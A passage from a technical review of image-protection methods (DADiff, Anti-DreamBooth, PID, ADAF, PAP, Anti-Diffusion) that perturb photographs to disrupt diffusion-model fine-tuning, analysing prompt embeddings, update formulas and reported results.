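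Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, found something similar when they set parts of the embedding to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used SSCD, a copy-detection score, to measure how closely the new picture matched the original. Removing all the word vectors left a score of 0.42, while removing the padding vectors reduced it to 0.07. Their 458 prompts were unusual because each made the model reproduce a picture from its training data, but the result agrees with the exchange experiment on ordinary prompts. A word may therefore strongly affect the picture even though its own vector has little effect after encoding. Editing the text changes the padding vectors only through the words, whereas DADiff can change each padding vector separately.

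### Whether this is an attack on the text encoder

Tang and colleagues class both the first stage of DADiff and the five-character attack by Zhuang and colleagues as prompt-level attacks, but the two target different networks. The five-character attack searches using only the text encoder, whereas DADiff runs that encoder just once to get a starting point and then exploits the denoiser's sensitivity to its text input.

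DADiff's first stage is therefore more accurately described as an attack on the denoiser through its text input. The encoder still matters indirectly, because the denoiser was originally trained only on embeddings from the encoder and had no chance to learn to handle others. An attack that uses other embeddings may cause a failure without revealing any fault in how the model processes language. The evidence on misspelled prompts is consequently of little use in judging whether DADiff's first stage works.

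### DADiff's first stage

The procedure takes a person's clean photographs, the original Stable Diffusion model and the instance prompt, and returns one embedding:

1. Run the text encoder on "a photo of sks person" and use the output as the starting embedding $c^0$.
2. Pick one of the 1,000 timesteps at random and add the corresponding amount of noise to the photographs' latents.
3. Let the denoiser predict the noise with the current embedding $c^k$ as its prompt, and compute the denoising loss.
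4. Compute the gradient $g$ of this loss with respect to $c^k$.
5. Divide $g$ by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, multiply by the step size $\alpha = 0.005$, and add the result to $c^k$.
6. Repeat from step 2 until 500 rounds are complete.

Step 5 is the following update:

$$c^{k+1} = c^k + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_1},\qquad g = \nabla_{c^k} L(\theta, x, c^k)$$

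There is no target picture or target word: any change that worsens the noise prediction counts as progress.

The gradient is divided by its L1 norm because its size varies widely from one timestep to another. Without this, a few timesteps with large gradients would account for most of the movement. The update also differs from the PGD step that DADiff later applies to pixels. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, whereas dividing by the norm preserves the proportions between entries and fixes the total size of the changes. For example, if an embedding had three numbers and the gradient was (3, −1, 0), the L1 norm would be 4 and the update would be (0.00375, −0.00125, 0). With signs alone, it would be (0.005, −0.005, 0).

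Tang and colleagues set no limit on how far the embedding may move in total. DADiff computes the adversarial embedding once, before it begins to perturb the photographs. It then alternates between fine-tuning the model and attacking it, as Anti-DreamBooth does, but keeps using the same embedding that made the original denoiser fail.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, which uses a related attack with a different objective. SAGE adds one extra vector to the embedding of a prompt such as "A photo of a cat". It starts the vector at zero and changes it by signed gradient steps until a group of image classifiers no longer detects a cat in the finished picture. One typical result made Stable Diffusion draw a car every time, although the embedding was still more similar to the cat prompt's (0.742)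 than to that of "A photo of a car" (0.546). SAGE must generate a picture to measure its objective, whereas each round of DADiff needs only one noise prediction. But SAGE optimises what the picture shows, while a high denoising loss on existing photographs is only indirect evidence that newly generated pictures will be bad.

### The pictures after 10, 50, 100 and 500 rounds

Tang and colleagues test this by generating pictures with the adversarial embedding in place of the ordinary one. They start from "A photo of a woman" instead of the "sks" prompt used in their main experiments. One row of pictures begins from random noise. The other begins from noise obtained by DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards from an existing picture to find noise that would lead to it again. The second row is the harder test because its starting noise already contains information about a particular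 picture.

They report that ten rounds are enough to stop the model from generating meaningful images. Less of the original structure and texture remains after 50 and 100 rounds, and the effect is stable by 500. The journal version, *Anti-Customization Adversarial Examples Against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2025), includes the same demonstration but describes the result more cautiously, stating that after ten rounds the model can no longer generate images with their "initial meaning". A meaningful picture of something other than a woman would fit this description but not the earlier one.

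The evidence in both versions is visual. Neither gives an FID, a CLIP score or a face detection rate for these pictures, or reports how many other prompts and starting noises gave similar results. Neither compares the effect with that of a random change of the same size, which would show whether the gradient caused the damage. The pictures make it plausible that optimised embeddings can disrupt generation, as SAGE demonstrated with measured success rates. Tang and colleagues also conclude that such embeddings can strengthen an attack on images, but this does not follow from pictures generated with the adversarial embedding itself, because an exploiter will use an ordinary prompt.

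### How far the printed formula can move the embedding

The claim about ten rounds is also hard to reconcile with the update formula. Neither version of the paper gives the distance between the starting embedding and the final one, but the formula puts an upper limit on it. Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm makes the absolute values of its entries sum to 1, so with a step size of 0.005, the absolute changes in one round sum to 0.005. The total change is therefore at most 0.05 after ten rounds and 2.5 after 500, and it is lower if later steps reverse earlier ones.

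If the total movement is spread evenly over the embedding's 59,136 numbers, each number changes by less than 0.000001 in ten rounds and by about 0.00004 in 500. The numbers in a CLIP prompt embedding are typically of the order of 1. If the program stored them in 16-bit precision, as much diffusion software does, rounding would erase most changes this small.

The movement could instead be concentrated in a few influential numbers, but even if it all fell on one, that number would shift by only 0.05 in ten rounds. If a typical entry has size 1, the length of the whole embedding (the square root of the sum of squares) is roughly 243. Ten rounds would change the embedding by at most 0.02% of that length, and 500 rounds by about 1%.

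For such a small change to ruin a picture, the denoiser would have to magnify it greatly. A technique called classifier-free guidance provides some magnification. The program predicts the noise with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference, by 7.5 in the experiments of Yi and colleagues. The noise in a latent consists of 16,384 random numbers and has a typical length of 128. To shift the guided prediction by a tenth of this, or 12.8, the denoiser's own output must shift by about 1.7. To produce that shift from the changes that ten rounds allow, the denoiser would have to magnify a change concentrated in one number about 34 times, and an evenly spread change more than 8,000 times.

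Much larger changes can be harmless. When Kim and No set the end marker's vector to zero, which changed 768 numbers at once, the pictures stayed almost identical, with an SSCD score of 0.95. Zeroing the vector is not a fair test of an adversarial change, because the neighbouring padding vectors carry nearly the same information and a gradient is designed to find the most damaging direction. The calculation makes a total collapse of the picture very unlikely, but it does not prove that ten rounds of the printed update are harmless.

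A simpler explanation is that the code scales the gradient differently from the formula. Ye and colleagues say they took the normalisation from MI-FGSM, an attack on image classifiers that Dong and colleagues published in 2018. The formula divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, but common implementations of MI-FGSM divide by their mean. MI-FGSM then adds the normalised gradients to a running total and keeps only the signs of that total, so multiplying all the gradients by the same constant makes no difference. DADiff's update to the embedding has no sign operation, so the same substitution would make every step 59,136 times larger.

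The table shows the greatest average change per number under different readings of the update, with a step size of 0.005 throughout.

| How the program scales the gradient | After 10 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Divides by the sum over the whole embedding, as printed | 0.0000008 | 0.00004 |
| Divides by the sum within each token's vector | 0.00007 | 0.003 |
| Divides by the mean over the whole embedding, or keeps only signs | 0.05 | 2.5 |

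The last row fits the reported pictures far better. Changing every number by 0.05 in a harmful direction could plausibly disrupt a generator within ten rounds. The limit of 2.5 after 500 rounds is also comparable to the range in Liu and colleagues' SAGE, where each number must stay between −2.5 and 2.5. DADiff's printed formula instead applies the limit of 2.5 to all the numbers together.

Only the code could show which step size was used, but neither version of the paper links to it, and there appears to be no public repository. If the program follows the printed formula, the adversarial embedding is nearly the same as the ordinary embedding of "a photo of sks person", and using it to guide an image attack would be almost the same as using the ordinary prompt. If the steps are thousands of times larger, the embedding may be very different from anything the text encoder produces. Anyone reimplementing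 DADiff from the paper has to choose between these readings and should report how far the embedding moved.

### An embedding that nobody could type

With either step size, the resulting embedding almost certainly matches no written prompt. The start marker always comes first, and tokens in CLIP's encoder can't take in information from later tokens, so the marker's vector is the same for every prompt. DADiff's update covers all 77 vectors, including this one, and once that vector changes, no text can produce the embedding exactly.

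Yi and colleagues found that this vector also receives, on average, more than 0.9 of the cross-attention weight in Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser, even though it contains no information about the prompt. A change to its value vector would therefore affect nearly every position in the image with little dilution. That makes it a promising target for a gradient attack, though an attacker who edits only text cannot change it. Tang and colleagues do not report which of the 77 vectors changed most, so it is unknown whether DADiff exploits this.

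An embedding that matches no real prompt exactly could still lie close to one, but unbounded optimisation does nothing to keep it there. Embeddings can end up far from those of real words even when the aim is to describe an image well. Kim and colleagues found that the look-up vectors learned by Textual Inversion often had a length above 20, compared with about 0.4 for real words. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a learned vector more than 50 times as long as the average for words such as "black" and "ceramic". Vectors this long disrupt the encoder, because its layers can hardly change their direction and the information about their position in the sentence almost disappears. These measurements are of the encoder's input, and nobody has published the corresponding figures for DADiff's output embedding.

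SAGE gives an idea of how much less often an attack succeeds when its prompt must be readable. Liu and colleagues note that their optimised vectors are usually far from the embeddings of human words. To get a readable prompt, they have a language model propose possible next words, keep the optimised vector near these candidates, and choose the closest one. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human judges confirmed success in 87.5% of searches for a free vector and 59.8% of searches for readable text. The standards for success also differed, since a free vector had to make more than 80% of the generated pictures fail, while a readable prompt had to make only 10% fail.

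Someone protecting photographs doesn't need a prompt that matches the embedding, because they can feed any embedding straight into the denoiser. Without a bound on the change to the embedding, however, the generator's failure is less informative, because a large enough change will break almost any generator. The protector needs an embedding whose effect on the denoiser can be imitated by a small change to the pixels, but the first stage of DADiff optimises only for a high denoising loss on clean photographs.

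## Why image protection usually leaves the prompt alone

The exploiter chooses the prompt, so an adversarial prompt cannot protect an image. But a defender who uses the denoiser to compute the perturbation still has to choose a prompt to give it.

### What the protector controls

Most work on protection follows Le and colleagues' scenario, in which the originals stay private and the exploiter can train only on perturbed photographs. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) adopts the same scenario and also lets the exploiter clean the images before training.

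The exploiter chooses everything else, including the version of Stable Diffusion, the fine-tuning method, the instance prompt and the prompts for new pictures. The exploiter's own copy of the text encoder, which fine-tuning may have changed, turns these prompts into embeddings. Posting a caption with the photograph would not help the protector, because a DreamBooth user writes the instance prompt themselves.

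An adversarial prompt would do damage only if the exploiter chose to type it or to load its embedding, and the exploiter has no reason to do either. It can still serve as a tool, however. The protector's calculation runs on the protector's own computer, with an embedding $c_p$ that nobody else needs to see. The exploiter later fine-tunes with a different embedding, $c_e$:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, c_p),\qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, c_e)$$

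Only $\delta$ passes from the first calculation to the second. The gradient that shapes $\delta$ depends on $c_p$, because every cross-attention layer feeds the embedding into the image features. The protector can set $c_p$ to a common prompt, an average of several prompts, or an embedding that no text could produce. The protection works only if the resulting pixels still disrupt the model under $c_e$, which is called cross-prompt transfer.

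Protection methods already use a tool of this kind, a surrogate model that they fine-tune to stand in for the exploiter's future model and discard once the perturbation is ready. The adversarial embedding in DADiff has the same role, although Tang and colleagues derive it from a single fixed prompt.

The protector also may not control all the photographs the exploiter trains on. Le and colleagues found that the identity score (ISM) rose from 0.33 to 0.43 when one of the exploiter's four training photographs was an unprotected original, and to 0.53 when two were. With no protection at all, the score was 0.63.

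### Anti-DreamBooth and its fixed prompt

The best perturbation depends on the model the exploiter will train, which in turn depends on the perturbation. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* calls this a "bootstrap paradox" and notes that it disappears with Textual Inversion, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

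Le and colleagues offer two approximations. Fully-trained surrogate model guidance (FSMG) fine-tunes a surrogate on clean photographs of the person, then runs PGD against it. Alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL) moves back and forth between training and attack. It needs two sets of photographs, a clean reference set and the set to protect:

1. Start the surrogate from the original Stable Diffusion weights.
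2. Copy the surrogate and fine-tune the copy with DreamBooth on the clean reference photographs.
3. Use PGD to change the photographs to be protected so that the copy's denoising loss on them rises.
4. Discard the copy and fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photographs.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 simulates the exploiter, who will also train on perturbed photographs. Fifty rounds of six PGD steps each, the setting Tang and colleagues also use, update the pixels 300 times. ASPL does not always beat the simpler FSMG. Its face detection failure rate (FDFR) was higher than FSMG's on VGGFace2 (0.63 versus 0.56) but lower on CelebA-HQ, another face dataset (0.31 versus 0.34).

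The training and attack steps all use the instance prompt "a photo of sks person" by default. Le and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many people keep the default identifier and prompt in DreamBooth's code. They call the setting "convenient" when the protector knows the model, identifier and prompt, and "adverse" when the protector doesn't know one of them.

Later work also leaves the prompt unchanged. The pseudocode of *DLADiff* (2025) passes a prompt to the denoiser but has no step for changing it. Park and colleagues test every method with the same prompt for all faces, again "a photo of sks person".

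### Removing the prompt from the calculation

The image encoder never receives the prompt, so a protector who attacks only this part of the model need not choose one. Li, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *PID*, built their prompt-independent defence on this idea. For each number in the latent, the encoder actually produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the program draws the latent at random from that distribution. PID uses PGD to maximise

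$$\lVert \mu(x+\delta)-\mu(x)\rVert_2^2 + \log\frac{\sigma(x+\delta)^2}{\sigma(x)^2}$$

The logarithm is there because the variance is normally tiny compared with the mean. When Li and colleagues simply added the changes in both, PGD moved mostly the mean. In fine-tuning, shifting the mean mainly made the generated pictures noisy, while raising the variance did more to stop the model from learning the face. PID needs about 5 GB of graphics memory, compared with 24 GB for methods that compute gradients through the denoiser.

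Avoiding the prompt does not guarantee better protection. PID did best in most of its own paper's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but on version 2.1 with VGGFace2 it did worse than FSMG and ASPL in several. *Anti-Diffusion* also tested version 2.1 on VGGFace2 and measured a worse ISM for PID (0.51) than for Anti-DreamBooth (0.24). PID's perturbations are also easier to see than ASPL's. Within the same pixel budget, PID's images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.9 decibels, as low as with random noise, while ASPL's had 35.9 (higher means closer to the original).

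Park and colleagues more recently found that PhotoGuard, an older attack on the encoder, protected photographs better than Anti-DreamBooth. They multiply ISM by the share of pictures in which a detector finds a face, so lower scores mean better protection. Unprotected photographs scored 0.443, those protected with Anti-DreamBooth 0.311 and those protected with PhotoGuard 0.151. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. *Anti-Diffusion* instead tests full DreamBooth on version 2.1, and ranks PhotoGuard far below Anti-DreamBooth. The best part of the model to attack therefore seems to depend on which model the exploiter uses and how they train it. Since Park and colleagues used one prompt for all faces, their comparison does not show whether encoder attacks lose less of their protection when the prompt changes.

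### Varying the text

A protector can also keep the denoiser in the calculation without tying the perturbation to one prompt. *Towards Prompt-robust Face Privacy Protection via Adversarial Decoupling Augmentation Framework* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this by replacing the instance prompt with an underscore or an empty string, and by adding random noise between −1 and 1 to every number in the prompt embedding. The noise is about as large as the embedding's own numbers, but it is not optimised to make the denoiser fail.

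They justify using the empty string by calling it a subset of any prompt. This is true of the text but not of the embeddings, because a real prompt's padding vectors carry much of its meaning, which an empty prompt's padding vectors don't contain.

The framework, ADAF, also pulls the model's reconstruction of the photograph towards a black image and disrupts the cross-attention weights. Wu and colleagues compared it with ASPL on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using six prompts that an exploiter might choose. In each case the exploiter used the same prompt for fine-tuning and generation, while ASPL had prepared its perturbation with "a photo of sks person". The table shows FDFR on CelebA-HQ; a higher FDFR means stronger protection.

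| Exploiter's prompt | ASPL | ADAF |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "a photo of t@t person" | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| "a photo of rjq person" | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| "a photo of ajwerq person" | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| "one picture of ajwerq person" | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| "a dslr portrait of rjq person" | 0.41 | 0.57 |

ASPL loses about half its effect when the exploiter uses an identifier other than "sks". ADAF's score also falls sharply, even though its perturbation never involved "sks", so ASPL's fixed prompt may not fully explain its loss. Wu and colleagues found a likely reason for both drops when they asked the original model to draw each identifier. "Sks" produced patterns resembling machine guns (the SKS is a rifle), while the other identifiers produced nothing related. They suspect that this existing meaning helps the perturbation spoil the model. If so, tests that use "sks", the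 field's default identifier, make protection look stronger than it would be against most other identifiers.

Identity scores (ISM) changed much less. They averaged 0.11 for both methods over the six prompts, compared with 0.46 for unprotected photographs. When the exploiter changed the prompt, the pictures contained more detectable faces, but those faces did not closely resemble the victim.

The changes to the text also contributed little to ADAF's advantage. In the ablation, average FDFR was 0.49 with an ordinary fixed sentence, 0.48 with the empty string and 0.53 with the underscore. With every other component in place, adding random noise to the embedding raised the score from 0.54 to 0.55. Averaging ASPL's attack over several written prompts did not help either. Li and colleagues measured a face similarity score, where lower is better, of 0.385 with one prompt, 0.407 with two and 0.401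 with four.

### What a fixed prompt costs

An exploiter can use a different prompt from the protector's when fine-tuning the model or when generating pictures with it. Protection papers often call both cases a prompt mismatch, but the two cases test different things. A new prompt at generation cannot undo what the model learned during fine-tuning, though it may draw on parts of the model that the perturbation damaged less.

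In tests by Le and colleagues on VGGFace2, changing only the generation prompt from "a photo of sks person" to "a dslr portrait of sks person" had opposite effects on different models. FDFR fell from 0.80 to 0.17 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.71 to 0.11 on version 1.5, but rose from 0.63 to 0.76 on version 2.1. Tang and colleagues measured nearly the same fall on version 1.5, from 0.78 to 0.10. Some protection remained on version 1.5, since the portraits in Le and colleagues' test had an ISM of 0.26, compared with 0.45 for unprotected photographs.

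*Anti-Diffusion* gives a more complete comparison by also changing the prompt that the protector uses. The table shows Anti-DreamBooth's results for all four combinations.

| Prompt in the test | Protector used "a photo of sks person" | Protector used "a dslr portrait of sks person" |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of sks person" | FDFR 0.60, ISM 0.24 | FDFR 0.48, ISM 0.20 |
| "a dslr portrait of sks person" | FDFR 0.37, ISM 0.27 | FDFR 0.40, ISM 0.25 |

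When the prompt changes, Anti-DreamBooth's score in the left column falls from 0.60 to 0.37, mostly because the portrait prompt is harder to protect against. Even a perturbation made specifically for that prompt reached only 0.40. The mismatched perturbation scored 0.12 lower than the matched one in one row and 0.03 lower in the other. By ISM, it was slightly better in the first row.

The paper labels the exploiter's prompt only as "test", so it is unclear whether the prompt changed for fine-tuning, generation or both. If only the generation prompt changed, the result conflicts with the rise that Le and colleagues saw on the same version of Stable Diffusion. *Anti-Diffusion*'s own method, which fits an embedding to the photograph instead of using a written prompt, scored 0.62 and 0.60, so a better embedding might still help.

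Li and colleagues always generate images with the same three prompts, which isolates the effect of the fine-tuning prompt. The protector used "a photo of sks person", and the exploiter tried alternatives such as "a photo of sks face". The table gives their face similarity scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5, first with a matching prompt and then with a mismatched one. The mismatched score comes from the fine-tuned model that reproduced the face best. They call the measure a face detection score, but it measures how closely generated faces resemble the training photographs.

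| Dataset and text encoder | FSMG | ASPL | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, encoder frozen | 0.342 → 0.374 | 0.330 → 0.370 | 0.205 → 0.254 |
| CelebA-HQ, encoder fine-tuned | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.353 → 0.412 | 0.257 → 0.303 |
| VGGFace2, encoder frozen | 0.294 → 0.321 | 0.312 → 0.326 | 0.203 → 0.230 |
| VGGFace2, encoder fine-tuned | 0.235 → 0.329 | 0.266 → 0.350 | 0.223 → 0.247 |

PID also gets weaker, even though it uses no prompt and so can't suffer from a mismatch. The increase in its score must come from the exploiter being free to pick a more effective prompt, so PID serves as a control for FSMG and ASPL. When the text encoder stays frozen, FSMG and ASPL lose no more protection than PID does. When the exploiter also trains the encoder, they lose between 0.01 and 0.07 more. Unprotected photographs scored 0.557 and 0.512 in that setting, so relying on one prompt weakens protection moderately.

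Some of the paper's numbers look like copying errors. For example, with mismatched prompts and a frozen encoder, three of the four scores for ASPL combined with PID are identical to those for PID alone. Differences of one or two hundredths therefore deserve little weight, but the larger losses with a trained encoder appear in both datasets.

### Images that no longer match their prompt

How a perturbation spoils fine-tuning may also depend on the prompt. *Investigating and Defending Shortcut Learning in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and Sun, 2024) used CLIP to classify photographs as "person" or "noise". Perturbed photographs moved away from "person", even though they still showed one. DreamBooth then trains the model to connect the prompt "a photo of sks person" with images that, by CLIP's measure, no longer fit it.

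Liu and colleagues suggest that the model resolves this contradiction by associating the noisy pattern with "sks". That word has few other associations, and linking it to a repeated pattern is easier than learning a face. They call this shortcut learning, in which a model learns a simple but misleading regularity in its training data. When they fine-tuned a model on Anti-DreamBooth's images and prompted it with "sks" alone, it produced noisy patterns.

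The CLIP result is indirect evidence, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 use only the text encoder of a CLIP-type model, and DreamBooth never passes the photographs through CLIP's image encoder. Changing the exploiter's wording is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues added "with XX noisy pattern" to the instance prompt and "without XX noisy pattern" to the prompt for the ordinary pictures of people. This gave the model other words to connect with the perturbation. They also used the "without" phrase when generating images.

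These phrases raised the identity score from 0.096 to 0.207 and the quality score, which runs from −1 to 1, from −0.634 to 0.105. Models trained on clean photographs scored 0.27 for identity and 0.21 for quality. The experiments used only four people, but an exploiter recovered much of the lost identity and quality by changing only the text and leaving the perturbed photographs alone. A protector who computes the perturbation with one plain instance prompt does not account for such changes to the text.

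## Prompt embeddings fitted to the image

A protector who cannot guess the exploiter's prompt can work one out from the photograph. The denoising loss is low when the prompt embedding helps the denoiser predict the noise in an image, so gradient steps that lower it lead towards an embedding that describes the image well:

$$c_x = \arg\min_{c}\ L(\theta, x, c)$$

The protector then uses PGD to raise the loss under the fitted prompt embedding, instead of the prompt "a photo of sks person" that Anti-DreamBooth would use. Fitting uses the same gradient as the first stage of DADiff, but to lower the loss rather than raise it. Tang and colleagues borrowed the idea of updating the embedding from null-text inversion, which fits embeddings to real images so that users can edit the images more faithfully, and reversed the sign of the update.

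### Which prompt to attack under

A perturbation computed under the most damaging prompt can be weaker than another perturbation, as a small example with invented losses shows. The protector chooses between two perturbations, and the exploiter between two prompts.

| | Loss under a well-fitting prompt | Loss under a badly fitting prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
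| Perturbation 1 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.525 |
| Perturbation 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A protector who considers only the badly fitting prompt picks perturbation 1, because it gives a loss of 0.90 and perturbation 2 gives only 0.60. The exploiter then uses the well-fitting prompt and gets a loss of 0.15, barely higher than with no protection. With perturbation 2, the loss is at least 0.40 whichever prompt the exploiter uses. Averaging the losses over the two prompts would also have led the protector to wrongly pick perturbation 1.

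The exploiter moves second and can try several prompts, so the protector should judge each perturbation by the lowest loss that any prompt can reach:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \min_{c}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, c)$$

Attacking under an adversarial embedding is closer to $\max_{\delta}\max_{c} L$, which corresponds to an exploiter who picks the prompt that works worst for them. A fitted embedding is therefore the better condition for computing the perturbation.

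This argument is limited because the inner minimum is over prompts for the protected image $x+\delta$, and a prompt fitted to the clean image may no longer be the best one. If some third prompt lowered the minimum loss for perturbation 2 to 0.12 without lowering it for perturbation 1, perturbation 1 would be the better choice after all. The protector therefore has to refit the prompt as the pixels change.

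Real exploiters also don't choose prompts by their denoising loss. A DreamBooth user writes a prompt and then fine-tunes the model to fit it. The formula describes Textual Inversion better, although that method changes only one look-up vector. If $c$ is unrestricted, the lowest loss may belong to an embedding that no text could produce, and the protector would then use the pixel budget against a threat that doesn't exist.

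### A cloud of prompts around the fitted one

Wan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*, attack under many embeddings scattered around a fitted one. Their method, PAP, treats the exploiter's prompt as random, with a distribution $Q$ in which prompts that describe the photograph are more likely, and maximises the average loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, c)\right]$$

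Nobody knows $Q$, so PAP replaces it with a Gaussian by Laplace approximation, a standard technique that matches the height and curvature of a distribution at its peak. Let $g(c)$ be proportional to the probability of embedding $c$, given the photograph and a reference prompt with embedding $c_0$. Near the peak $c_x$,

$$\log g(c)\approx \log g(c_x)-\tfrac12\,(c-c_x)^{\top}H\,(c-c_x),\qquad H=-\nabla_c^2\log g(c)\big|_{c_x}$$

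There is no linear term because the slope at a peak is zero. Taking the exponential of both sides gives a Gaussian with mean $c_x$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. A sharp peak has a large $H$, which makes the Gaussian narrow.

To find the mean, PAP starts from the embedding of "a photo of sks person" and lowers the denoising loss for 15 steps. Each step follows a running average of the gradients, which smooths out differences between timesteps:

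$$m_i=\beta\, m_{i-1}+(1-\beta)\,\nabla_c L,\qquad c_i=c_{i-1}-r\,m_i$$

with $\beta=0.5$ and $r=0.001$. The fit reuses a single noise sample where the definition asks for an average over many. This shortcut seems harmless: with 5 to 20 noise samples, the similarity between the generated pictures and the originals hardly changed.

The covariance needs a more drastic simplification. With 59,136 numbers in the embedding, $H$ would have about 3.5 billion entries. Wan and colleagues assume that it is one unknown number times the identity matrix and use the denoising loss in place of $-\log g$. Inserting $c_0$ into the Taylor formula then gives one equation for one unknown, and the variance of the Gaussian is

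$$\sigma^2=\frac{\lVert c_0-c_x\rVert_2^2}{2\left[L(c_0)-L(c_x)\right]}$$

For example, if fitting moved the embedding by 0.2 and lowered the loss from 0.12 to 0.10, the variance would be 0.04/0.04 = 1.

The pixel attack is ordinary PGD, except that every step draws a new embedding from this Gaussian along with a new timestep and new noise. It takes 50 steps of size 1/255 within a perturbation budget of 0.05.

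### How wide the cloud is

In the example above, the noise added during sampling is also a problem, because it is far larger than the change made by fitting. Fitting moved the whole embedding by 0.2, but sampling then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the embedding's 59,136 numbers. A typical sample therefore lies about 243 away from the mean, more than a thousand times the distance that fitting moved the embedding.

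This result doesn't depend on the chosen numbers. Wan and colleagues report that the denominator of the formula stays below 1 in their experiments, so the standard deviation for each number in the embedding is larger than the distance from $c_0$ to $c_x$. A typical sample lies at least 243 times that distance from the mean. At this scale, the fitted embedding and the ordinary one are practically the same point. If the code follows the printed formula, PAP does little more than add heavy noise to the embedding of "a photo of sks person".

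The cause is that Wan and colleagues use the denoising loss in place of a negative log-probability. Moving one standard deviation from the mean in any direction should lower the log-probability by 0.5, so the loss should rise by 0.5, which is a very large change for a loss below 1. By the same quadratic formula, a typical sample would have a loss of about 30,000. Wan and colleagues call the error of the Taylor approximation negligible because the samples are close to the mean, but their own variance formula implies that the samples are not close to it.

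They also show that, if $H$ is diagonal, the cosine dissimilarity between their covariance matrix and the exact one is at most 0.0909. Cosine dissimilarity ignores scale, so this limit would hold even if their matrix were a thousand times too large.

One of their controls, run on VGGFace2, fits this reading. It replaced the estimated variance with fixed values. A variance of 5 gave an FDFR of 0.65 and an ISM of 0.38, compared with 0.67 and 0.34 for the estimated variance. The estimate helps a little, but noise with a fixed variance does nearly as well. They describe the control only as adding noise to "the input", so it is unclear whether the control kept the fitted mean.

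### PAP's results on unseen prompts

PAP protects well when the exploiter changes the generation prompt. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamBooth on photographs of 50 people from each of two face datasets, and on 100 paintings by five artists from the WikiArt collection. They then generated pictures with the prompt used to make the perturbation and nine others, including "a cyberpunk style photo of sks person" and "a caricature sketch of sks person". The table gives the average similarity between the generated pictures and the originals, computed from CLIP's image embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower values mean stronger protection.

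| Dataset | Unprotected | Anti-DreamBooth | PAP | PAP, fitted from an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 0.784 | 0.637 | 0.554 | 0.72 |
| VGGFace2 | 0.657 | 0.548 | 0.516 | 0.61 |
| WikiArt | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.564 | 0.69 |

With only the original prompt, PAP and Anti-DreamBooth performed almost equally. Both had an FDFR of 0.68, and their ISM was 0.33 and 0.34 respectively. PAP's advantage therefore comes from the other prompts, as expected of a method designed to be independent of the prompt. PAP also kept its advantage when the identifier changed from "sks" to "t@t", with a similarity on CelebA-HQ of 0.575, compared with 0.696 for Anti-DreamBooth.

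The last column of the table shows how much PAP depends on its starting point. When the fit began from an empty prompt, most of the protection disappeared, and PAP did worse than Anti-DreamBooth on all three datasets. Wan and colleagues explain that the fit takes so few steps that it can reach a good embedding only if it starts near one, and that the variance formula also needs a sensible $c_0$. With PAP, the protector doesn't need to guess the exploiter's exact wording, but still has to supply a rough description.

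On WikiArt, the similarity also fell as the number of fitting steps rose, from 0.646 with none to 0.587 with ten and 0.548 with 25. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of fitting from that of the noise. With no steps, $c_x$ equals $c_0$, so there is no noise and the method reduces to Anti-DreamBooth. More steps probably also widen the Gaussian. Separating the two effects would take one run with the fitted embedding and no noise, and another with the same noise around the ordinary embedding.

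Wan and colleagues acknowledge that many sampled embeddings may not correspond to any meaningful sentence, and suggest rejecting those in future work. They also plot the ten test prompts, which fall inside the modelled cloud, as evidence that the cloud covers natural language. However, the plot shows only two of the 59,136 dimensions, and a cloud this wide would contain almost any prompt.

### Refitting while the photograph changes

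*Anti-Diffusion* comes closer to the max-min formula, because it fits the embedding again after each change to the pixels. It works in five rounds, each with three stages:

1. Take 30 steps that lower the denoising loss on the current version of the photograph by changing the embedding. The first round starts from an empty prompt, and later rounds continue from the previous embedding.
2. Take ten PGD steps on the pixels under the new embedding $\hat c$.
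3. Fine-tune the denoiser for 20 steps on the perturbed photograph, again with $\hat c$ as the prompt.

The last stage simulates the exploiter, as in Anti-DreamBooth, except that the simulated exploiter also uses a fitted embedding instead of a written instance prompt. The protector needs neither a prompt nor a second set of clean photographs. The whole process takes about three minutes on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card.

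In the second stage, PGD lowers a cost with two parts:

$$-\,L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat c)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert M_{\text{target}}-M(x+\delta,\hat c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Because of the minus sign, lowering the first part raises the denoising loss. In the second part, $M$ is the cross-attention map, which records how much weight each image position gives to each token. The target $M_{\text{target}}$ is a matrix of zeros. To save memory, the method uses only the maps with 16 by 16 image positions.

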